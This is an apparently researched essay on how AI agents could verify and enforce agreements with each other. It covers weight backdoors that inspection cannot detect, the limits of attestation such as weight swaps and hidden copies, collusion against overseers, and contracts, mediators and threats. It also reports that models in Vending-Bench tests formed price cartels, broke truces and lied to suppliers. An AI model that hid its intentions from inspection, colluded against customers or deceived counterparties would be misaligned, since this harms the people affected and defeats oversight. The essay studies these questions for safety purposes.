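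This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who reads the weights, since they might find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result for that case, covering two kinds of simple network that start from random features of the data. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can then tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

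This result doesn't cover today's AI agents. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of pretrained models don't. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks, including language models, but their method requires scrambling programs in a way that is still impractical.

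Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the trainer of a deep network can plant a backdoor in it under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is a secret vector that, when added to any input, produces a quite different input that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find a comparable pair of inputs in a reasonable time. If an alarm system ran on such a network, the network's trainer could disguise a dangerous input as a harmless one.

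More computing power would not help the inspector detect the backdoor. When the first layer compresses the input heavily, honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution of weights, so no method can reliably tell them apart. This is because honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them. The backdoored network differs only in that its trainer knows one of these pairs, and reading the weights cannot reveal what the trainer knows. This counts against the hope that more intelligent agents would simply be better at reading weights.

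The same construction does let an inspector establish who trained a network. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on two inputs, zero and z, and checking that the outputs nearly coincide. Nobody else could have produced z. With a further cryptographic technique, the trainer can prove this repeatedly without giving the secret away. B could then rely on the reputation of A's developer even though it can't predict A's behaviour. (The proof would not show that the later layers are unchanged, since the secret lies in the first.)

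No one yet knows whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a working language model. Detectors can do very well against known attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that write by filling in masked words instead of going from left to right. Across two attacks and four models, it detected 99.3 percent of cases on average with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, while the best method adapted from other models detected 54.8 percent.

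If an inspection of A had the same error rates, the older method would barely support cooperation when the prize for cheating is 3, and the new one would support it up to a prize of about 136. However, these rates come from attacks that nobody designed to evade this detector. The method also presumably needs an input that contains the trigger, because it measures how strongly each word of an input affects the answer, and A would have no reason to supply such an input before the deal.

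B could instead try to make backdoors harmless without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that B could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that A followed the agreed algorithm. That is feasible for a network that A trains specially for the deal, though the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. They also suggest adding random noise to the inputs, but this disrupts a backdoor only if B knows roughly how large a change triggers it.

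### Whether those weights are running

Even if B has inspected and approved a set of weights, A could run different ones. The main technical safeguard against this is remote attestation, in which a computer chip certifies which software it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of the chip that encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the computer's owner.

1. When the protected region starts up, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the code and data that it loads.
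2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. B checks the signature, which shows that the fingerprint comes from a genuine chip.
4. B compares the fingerprint with that of the version it inspected.

If the fingerprint covers the weights, changing even one would produce a mismatch. This resembles Tennenholtz's copy-matching, but B only has to recognise the version of A that it approved, so A and B don't have to be identical.

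Attestation could also let an agent prove something about itself without revealing its plans or its lowest price. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer could prove facts about its computations to a regulator without revealing the model's weights or training data. Two agents could do the same by agreeing on a test program and running it on one agent's weights inside a protected region that releases only the result. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), researchers have already used secure hardware to certify models' scores for accuracy, fairness and safety.

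The hardware has only recently begun to suit large models, which run on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes two separate checks, one showing that the virtual machine is in the expected state and the other that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia Hopper chip in its confidential mode. B needs both, because the GPU check doesn't show which model is running. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still judged the technology better suited to tasks on a single GPU than to frontier training runs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that covers several linked GPUs, encrypts the traffic between them and protects the weights throughout.

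Attestation has several weak points, and better chips would not fix some of them. The fingerprint describes what the chip loaded at launch. An agent then reads instructions, messages and web pages, any of which may change what it does, so two agents with the same fingerprint could later behave quite differently. B could insist that the fingerprint also cover A's starting instructions, but it can't cover text A hasn't read yet.

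Someone could also swap a model after its weights are checked but before they are used, because the main processor usually verifies the model and then passes it to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes to prevent this by verifying the weights on the GPU that will run them.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the chip and the company behind it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three factors: how well the secure hardware works, whether the list of approved fingerprints is up to date, and how far the verifier trusts the vendor's system for vouching for its chips. A manufacturer could sign a false report, or a government could force it to. A also has the chip in its own building, with plenty of time to look for a flaw. So attestation still requires an outside authority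 that both sides trust, which competitors have often lacked, and the chipmaker takes that role. Two companies might well accept this, but two rival states probably would not if one of them had power over the manufacturer.

Finally, attestation shows which weights are running but not what they will do. If the weights that B approved contain a backdoor, the fingerprint will still match.

### Copies that the deal does not bind

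Attestation can prove that a particular program is running on a particular chip, but it can't rule out other programs running elsewhere. Suppose A promises not to undercut B's prices, and B verifies the copy of A that made the promise. Even if that copy keeps the promise, a second copy under another name can still offer B's customers lower prices.

People and firms can also cheat this way, by acting through a relative or a subsidiary. But a person has one body, which makes hiding difficult and gives the authorities someone to punish. A copy of an AI agent is as skilled as the original, and there may be no sign of whom it works for. If the copy's customers or victims can't connect it to A, A's reputation doesn't suffer.

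This could make the rest of the inspection worthless. A will cheat by the route most likely to succeed, so m is at least the chance of success by that route. Suppose a defector has a 1 percent chance of hiding its intentions in the weights and a 1 percent chance of defeating the attestation, but can always use an outside copy. Then m is 1, and B should expect A to defect.

One remedy is to control the resource instead of the agent. Outside copies don't matter in Tennenholtz's disk-space example, because the trusted computer controls all access to the disk. The same approach would work for money in a joint account, but not for a promise to stay out of a market or not to attack someone, because no single machine controls every way of breaking such a promise.

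To verify promises of that kind, B would have to know about every computer that could run A, which would be closer to arms control than to reading code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses ways for a regulator or treaty body to check claims about how AI developers use their chips, and it classifies attestation for that purpose as still needing research. Large agents would probably be easiest to track because each copy needs a lot of expensive hardware, while smaller agents could run on machines that nobody monitors.

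### When partial knowledge is enough

Agents will usually know something about each other, but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's real program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same one. With full transparency, the belief always identifies the right program, and with no transparency, it is the same whatever program the opponent submits.

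A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. A well-hidden backdoor or a successful swap of weights would allow this, and an unbound copy has much the same effect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) lead to exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

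Both programs cooperating cannot be an equilibrium, because A could substitute a program that looks the same to B but defects. B's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still cooperate, and A would get 3 instead of 2. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its program when the other always defects.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one opaque agent is enough to prevent cooperation. The proof applies to each player separately. A player that can deviate undetected must be making its best reply to the other's move, and in this game the best reply is always to defect. If A defects, B gets 0 by cooperating but could secure at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects. B therefore gains nothing by being open about its workings if A can hide its own.

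The theorem covers cases where deviations are completely undetectable. To study cases between that extreme and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The programs were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, the proof-based DUPOC and CUPOD, and four that simulate their opponents. Each program worked out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with, then cooperated if the total probability of facing one of them was at least a fixed threshold, which the researchers call caution.

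They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes on average. They varied it in two ways. In one set of simulations, programs were harder to tell apart when they behaved more alike, and in the other, when their code was more alike.

In the behavioural set, with caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency rose to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it under replicator dynamics. A transparency of 0.48 roughly equals narrowing eight equally likely programs down to three. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

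| Caution | When similar behaviour blurs programs | When similar code blurs programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programs that require certainty before cooperating need full transparency, while those that require only even odds need very little information. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

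The suddenness of the change suggests that a small improvement in inspection could sometimes turn general defection into general cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about agents colluding against their overseers, so they see the threshold as a limit to stay below.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the set-up, which uses eight toy programs, and nobody has measured where a pair of real agents would fall on this scale. The single threshold also depends on an assumption about how long certain proofs have to be, which is an open problem in logic. The length of these proofs decides how DUPOC fares against two of the other programs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and then disappear as transparency rises.

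### Cooperating with whoever is similar

An agent may need to know only how similar its partner's decision-making is to its own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see a single number, which measures how differently they make the decision at hand. Each principal submits a policy that cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and otherwise defects.

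In the simplest example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, the number never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. If A cheats a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so B sees a number above 1, and defects, 10 percent of the time. A defects 20 percent of the time, because its threshold has fallen and the number it sees has risen. With the usual payoffs, A gains 1 each time it defects and loses 2 each time B does, so on average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, and cheating gets it nothing. If B's cooperation were worth 3 to A instead of 2, A would lose by cheating.

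Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, based on a suitable measure of how much the players differ, can support every outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold it to. Full transparency achieves essentially the same, but it allows many lopsided equilibria. They find that the single number has an advantage here, because in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium for the players gives them equal payoffs.

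Agents do not easily learn to cooperate in this way. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs where each network simply learned its best response to the other, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do as well as it could against random opponents, then trained the two networks against each other. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but less after the second.

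Language models respond to similarity without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at the highest scores.

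Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If A thinks B would follow its defection with probability b, A expects 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good when b is 1/2 or more. This is the condition from the inspection example, with b in place of 1 − m. With a prize of 101, the models would therefore need a similarity of at least 99 percent.

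The reasoning behind it is controversial because it treats A's own choice as evidence about B's. This is acceptable under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice does not change what B does. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute because, in their set-up, a principal who submits a less cooperative policy changes the number that the other agent sees.

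The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing answers on a particular test, but the choice of test made little difference to whether they cooperated. When the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. When models read another model's answers and reasoning and then rated their own similarity to it, they gave high scores, even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers differed greatly.

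In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, the similarity score is useful because an agent cannot become less cooperative without changing it. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, the scores come from tests of knowledge, morals or personality that are separate from the game. An agent could give the same answers on all of these tests and still defect in the game, and the other agent could not detect this from the scores.

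## What could bind an AI agent to its promises?

A commitment device changes what an agent can do, or what it stands to gain, so that breaking a promise becomes impossible or not worthwhile. Signed contracts and time locks on safes are both examples. If agent B knows that agent A would lose money by cheating, B can deal with A even if it can't read A's weights to judge what A is likely to do.

Human rivals know these devices well, but someone has to operate them, and cartels and states often had no one to do it. AI agents would have some new ways to operate them, including a program, a chip and a modified version of the agent itself.

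### Contracts with side payments

A contract can penalize defection without preventing it. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has these payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice. The contract needs no outside money, because each payment goes from one player to the other.

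The contract works only if both players sign it. If only B bound itself to pay 2 for defecting, B would cooperate, and A would defect and get 3. Each player would therefore like the other to sign alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of cooperation devices presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the *CoopEval* experiments, a contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

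Side payments can also enable deals that would otherwise fail. Suppose A chooses between one option that gives A nothing and B 10, and another that gives A 1 and B nothing. Without a side payment, A takes the second option. If B commits to paying A 5 for choosing the first, both end up with 5.

The enforcer has to find out who defected and move the money, but it doesn't have to control what either player does. Between people, a court usually does this. Nobody can sue an AI agent itself, so a court would have to collect from its principal, which is workable for two companies in one country but not for two rival states. Agents might still use contracts much more than people do, because they could draft and check one for a deal worth a few cents, where a lawyer's fee would far exceed the gains.

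Payment also has to be worth roughly as much to the recipient as to the giver. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this condition fails for an object its owner is emotionally attached to. It fails completely for Fearon's gunslingers, because a gunslinger who is killed can't be compensated.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that follows a published rule to act for the players who delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player can choose its own move instead of delegating. The table gives A's payoff.

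| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if B delegates. This resembles Tennenholtz's copy-matching program, except that the decision to delegate replaces the matching text. The players don't have to show each other any code, because they only need to know the mediator's rule and trust the mediator to follow it.

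A player who delegates to a mediator hands over control of its move, so the mediator can enforce that move without any payment. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes. Among human competitors, the closest equivalent is probably the joint sales agency that some long-lived cartels used. A firm that sells only through the agency can't undercut its partners, but a firm that can secretly sell from its own warehouse still can. A mediator for AI agents would have the same problem if an agent had copies that the mediator didn't control.

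Larger groups need harsher rules. In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player has 1 and can put it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If one player stays out and the mediator still contributes for the other two, those two end with 1 each and the outsider with 2, so everyone would rather be the outsider. The mediator therefore has to withhold the two willing players' contributions if anyone refuses, which leaves all three with 1.

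### Money held by code

When people buy a house, a lawyer or escrow agent often holds the money in escrow until the seller hands over the property. A program can do this too. Two AI agents could each send a deposit to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program pays out the money according to its rules, and neither agent can take its deposit back early. The network of computers enforces the rules, so the agents need no court or trusted individual.

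A larger deposit can make up for poorer detection of cheating. If A loses a deposit of d with probability q when it defects, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 − qd to A, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when d is 1/q or more. The deposit must be at least 1 if every defection is caught, and at least 10 if only a tenth are.

A deposit becomes expensive when the stakes are high. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator is 101, the deposit has to be 99/q, where q is the chance that a betrayal is detected. That comes to 990 if only one betrayal in ten is detected. False alarms raise the required deposit further, because honest agents then sometimes lose theirs too. An agent can't back a promise with more than it or its principal can afford to lock away. A deposit also won't deter anyone who expects a betrayal to leave the other party unable to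 collect.

Detecting a breach is also harder for a smart contract than for a lawyer. The program can confirm that a digital payment has arrived on its ledger, but not that a parcel reached a warehouse or that B did a job properly. Somebody has to report those facts, and that person could be bribed. Escrow by code is therefore most dependable when both sides' obligations are digital.

A program also carries out its rules when they contain a mistake. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took currency worth tens of millions of dollars. A lawyer would presumably have refused to pay out. Most of the network's participants then agreed to change the ledger to return the money, so code enforces an agreement only as long as the people who run the network leave it alone.

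### Hardware that runs an agreed program

Attestation lets B check which program A's chip has loaded, but this commits A only if the program controls something that A can't use without it. For example, the protected region of the chip could generate the secret key to an account and never release it. The program inside would sign only the payments that the agreement allows, so A would own the computer but be unable to spend the money in any other way. Some shops use time-locked safes in a similar way, so that staff can't open them even if a robber threatens them.

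The chip enforces the program, and the agents have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They could run a mediator on the chip, give the mediator their plans or lowest prices, and have it release only the final decision.

But hardware is much better at preventing actions than at compelling them. A can always switch the computer off. That does no harm if A promised not to spend the money, but it lets A break a promise to keep paying B every month. The agents could require a deposit that A loses if the program stops responding. They would also need to stop A from restarting the program from an old saved state to recover a spending allowance A had already used. The program could guard against that by keeping its records on a machine that A doesn't control.

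### Self-modification

An agent could also change itself so that it no longer wants to break its promise. The altered agent would then enforce the promise itself. People do something similar when they cultivate a conscience or a sense of loyalty, but they do it slowly and can't choose the result or prove it to a stranger.

Self-modification, if it worked, could solve a problem that the other devices can't. In the example of the rising rival, B attacks now because A can't bind itself to leave B a decent share later. A court or a deposit may not help, since a power strong enough to take the prize might also ignore the court or seize the deposit. But if A made itself unable to demand more than half, B could expect 5 from peace and only 4 from war. A would also gain, because it would avoid a war now.

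B would still have to verify the change, which raises the same difficulties of reading weights and finding hidden copies. The change also has to last. A sincerely altered agent would not want to undo it, but its principal might keep a backup of the old version and restore it when the promise became inconvenient. Today's agents don't usually control their own weights. They can rewrite their notes or instructions, but they can reverse those edits a minute later. Their developers can train them to keep promises, but training only makes this more likely, and it may change other behaviour too. An agent that overcame these problems could bind itself to threats as easily as to promises.

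### How language models use contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with the older remedies of repetition and reputation, using the same AI agents for all of them. They tested six agents built on five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All are well behind the current frontier. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, and had the agents play four games:

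- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over another $4 while a partner decides whether to share the returns or keep them.
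- The three-player game with the shared pot.

Under repetition, the same agents kept playing together, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, and could see a record of the last three rounds. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight. Under reputation, agents changed partners after every round and could see what a new partner had done recently. A fuller version of the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

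To choose a contract or mediator, each agent first wrote a proposal. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. Each agent could still refuse to sign the winning contract or to delegate to the winning mediator.

In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, though repetition and reputation can do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it by following a plan and falling back on that equilibrium when anyone deviates. For reputation, the strongest form of the proof needs the fuller record. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, with everybody refusing every contract. So the theory doesn't predict whether players will cooperate, and it gives little reason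 to expect one arrangement to do better than another.

The agents did much better with some than with others. The table gives payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, all six agents equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
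| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the game with the pot. The other models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step.

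Reputation failed because agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. Agents therefore had little reason to build a good reputation. They did worse with the fuller record, although it should have helped them tell a partner that had cheated from one that had only punished a cheat. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues contrast the weak results for reputation with an earlier experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help went on to help others, not whether people judged a partner by its record.

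Contracts worked well partly because one good draft was enough for everybody. Once an agent had signed a good contract, its remaining decision was easy. In the game with the pot, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. The figure for the Prisoner's Dilemma was 81 percent. The trust game was harder, and most agents proposed a good contract only 50 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Claude.

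Mediation was a little harder for the agents, because they had to see why giving up control was in their interest. GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option, but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. It averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86.

Payoffs were high on average but unequal across models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

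### What selection added

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics. Tewolde and colleagues began with the six agents in equal numbers and ran 1,000 steps, as if users were gradually switching to whichever agent earned more. They could not do this for reputation, because its results don't break down into separate match-ups.

Selection made cooperation rarer without an arrangement and nearly universal with one. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. If half of the population always cooperates and half always defects, cooperators average a payoff of 1 and defectors average 2, so the cooperators die out. If there is a mediator, and half delegate to it while half defect, two delegators get 2 each when they meet and every other pair gets 1 each. Delegators then average 1.5 and defectors average 1, so the defectors die out.

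An agent that does well in a mixed population can do badly later. In the game with the pot, under contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, presumably because it had earned a lot from agents that later disappeared.

The scores near 1 are less impressive than they look, because no agent learned anything. Selection only removed the agents that handled the arrangement badly, leaving a group whose members cooperated with each other. Tewolde and colleagues included no agents built to find loopholes in contracts or to win votes for a biased mediator, and leave these to future work. They also ran each match-up only three times, so the result for any single pairing is much less reliable than the averages over more than 50,000 decisions.

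The largest limitation is that the experiment guaranteed enforcement. The researchers' software made every payment and every move that a mediator had promised. No agent could hide a defection, refuse to pay, bribe the mediator or send a second copy of itself to play. With the contract worked out above, if the payment arrived only half the time, cooperating would lose its advantage, since defecting against a cooperator would be worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average. The scores of 0.70 and 0.80 therefore describe agents with a perfect enforcer. Repetition needs no enforcer, so its rise from 0.59 to 0.99 is perhaps the more useful result for agents without one.

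### Price agreements that nothing enforced

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has run many games in which agents make promises to one another without any such help. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. They could all earn more by keeping prices high, but each could take customers from the rest by charging slightly less.

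Many of the models tried to fix prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models had. In the five games covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called its plan "technically collusion" in its reasoning and went ahead with it.

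AI agents have readily made and broken agreements with their competitors. Over the summer, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, reporting on an earlier Andon Labs post, says Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times (2026) gives the same counts and adds that GPT-5.6 Sol once suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

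Neither report says how many truces the models made, so these counts can't be used to calculate how often they kept their word. It is also unclear whether breaking truces helped the models. Vending Times reported that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that is its score on Andon Labs' leaderboard for models that run a machine alone. TechRepublic reported that GPT-5.6 Sol won and broke far fewer truces.

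These models met the same rivals throughout a simulated year, and such repetition can support cooperation, although the final day was known in advance. Their cartels still broke down much as human ones do. This suggests that a model's willingness to make an agreement is poor evidence that it will keep it. It doesn't prove that enforcement would have kept the cartels together, because CoopEval used different models and a different task.

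By contrast, the next group of models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude at all in four Arena games in September 2026. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But these models were not more honest in general. All three lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from competitors, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

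In the summer games, every broken truce benefited customers by lowering prices. Binding contracts could probably have prevented all 14 breaches, and customers would have kept paying the cartel's price. Tewolde and colleagues advise caution in using their results because the same devices could help agents collude.

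## What remains difficult when agreements can be enforced?

A contract can hold the parties only to terms they have already chosen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the choice is easy, because both players expect mutual defection without a deal and both prefer mutual cooperation. Most deals require more negotiation. If a seller would accept any price above 40 and a buyer would pay anything below 60, both gain from a sale at any price in between, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one. Perfect enforcement would stop them from breaking an agreement, but they could still fail to reach one.

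### Too many possible agreements

Tennenholtz showed that programs that read each other can sustain almost any outcome in which each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proved a more complete version for two players. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a lawyer with fixed instructions or a shop's promise to match a competitor's price, and each device responds to the other. Either player can also ignore the devices and play as usual.

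One of their examples is a game in which A and B can each fight for a prize of 10 or relinquish it.

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without commitments, both players fight and get 2 each, because fighting is better whatever the other does. Drawing lots for the prize would give them 5 each on average. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only programs that randomise separately. Such programs would sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, so the best equal result is 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues add a lottery that neither player can rig. In a simple version, each player submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, and A wins if the numbers match. A player who picks at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other does.

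But the lottery doesn't have to be fair. Suppose both devices name a lottery that A wins 80 percent of the time, and each device fights if the other names anything else. A then gets 8 on average and B gets 2. B can't gain by switching, because A's device would fight and B would get at most 2. A lottery that gives B 8 and A 2 is also an equilibrium, as is any lottery in between. If A acquired a weapon that left B with 0 in a fight, B would gain nothing by refusing even a lottery that A always won. Agents that can do more harm to each other can therefore sustain more unequal agreements.

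Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where no sale takes place unless both sign the same one. They think the two would probably agree on a contract if they could talk first. *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft by Xiong (2018), claims that a suitable procedure can always produce an efficient outcome, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. In the game above, though, the lottery that favours A and the lottery that favours B are both efficient, so guaranteeing efficiency would not settle which one the players get.

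Private information makes cooperation harder. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players with private information can sustain only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, this limit disappears because players can also disclose their information on condition that the others do. In theory, then, agents that could both prove private facts and bind themselves to agreements would escape Fearon's two main causes of war, but they would still have to choose among the many agreements open to them.

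### When both sides commit to too much

Suppose A and B have to divide 10, and each names the least it will accept. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are a Nash equilibrium, whether they are 5 and 5 or 9 and 1.

If A binds itself to accept no less than 7, and B finds out in time, B's best reply is to ask for 3, so A gains by committing first. But B can reason the same way. If both bind themselves to 7 before either sees what the other has done, their demands add up to 14 and both get nothing. Each would now take 3, but neither can lower its demand.

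This can happen even when both agents reason well. Suppose A thinks that B has committed to 7 with probability q and will otherwise ask for 3. Committing to 7 gives A an average of 7(1 − q), while asking for 3 guarantees it 3. Committing is better whenever q is below 4/7, so A may commit even if it thinks B probably has too. If each agent commits to 7 with probability 4/7 and otherwise asks for 3, neither can do better with any other demand. They then both get nothing about a third of the time and average only 3 each.

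The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI agents can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both could lock in the demand before either finds out.

Faster verification would shorten the delay but wouldn't remove the advantage of going first. It could even make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose a program reads B's demand and claims whatever is left. That is the best possible reply to any fixed demand, so B does best by demanding nearly everything.

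### Threats and the race to commit

The power to commit makes threats credible as well as promises. Suppose A tells B to hand over 3, or A will do damage that makes B lose 5 and A lose 1. If B refuses, A only loses by going ahead, so B can ignore the threat. But if A has irrevocably instructed a program to do the damage unless B complies, B loses 3 by complying and 5 by refusing. B therefore complies, and A never loses the 1.

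B could protect itself by committing never to pay, as long as A learned of this before making the threat. If A's program were already running, B's commitment would come too late, and A would lose 1 and B would lose 5.

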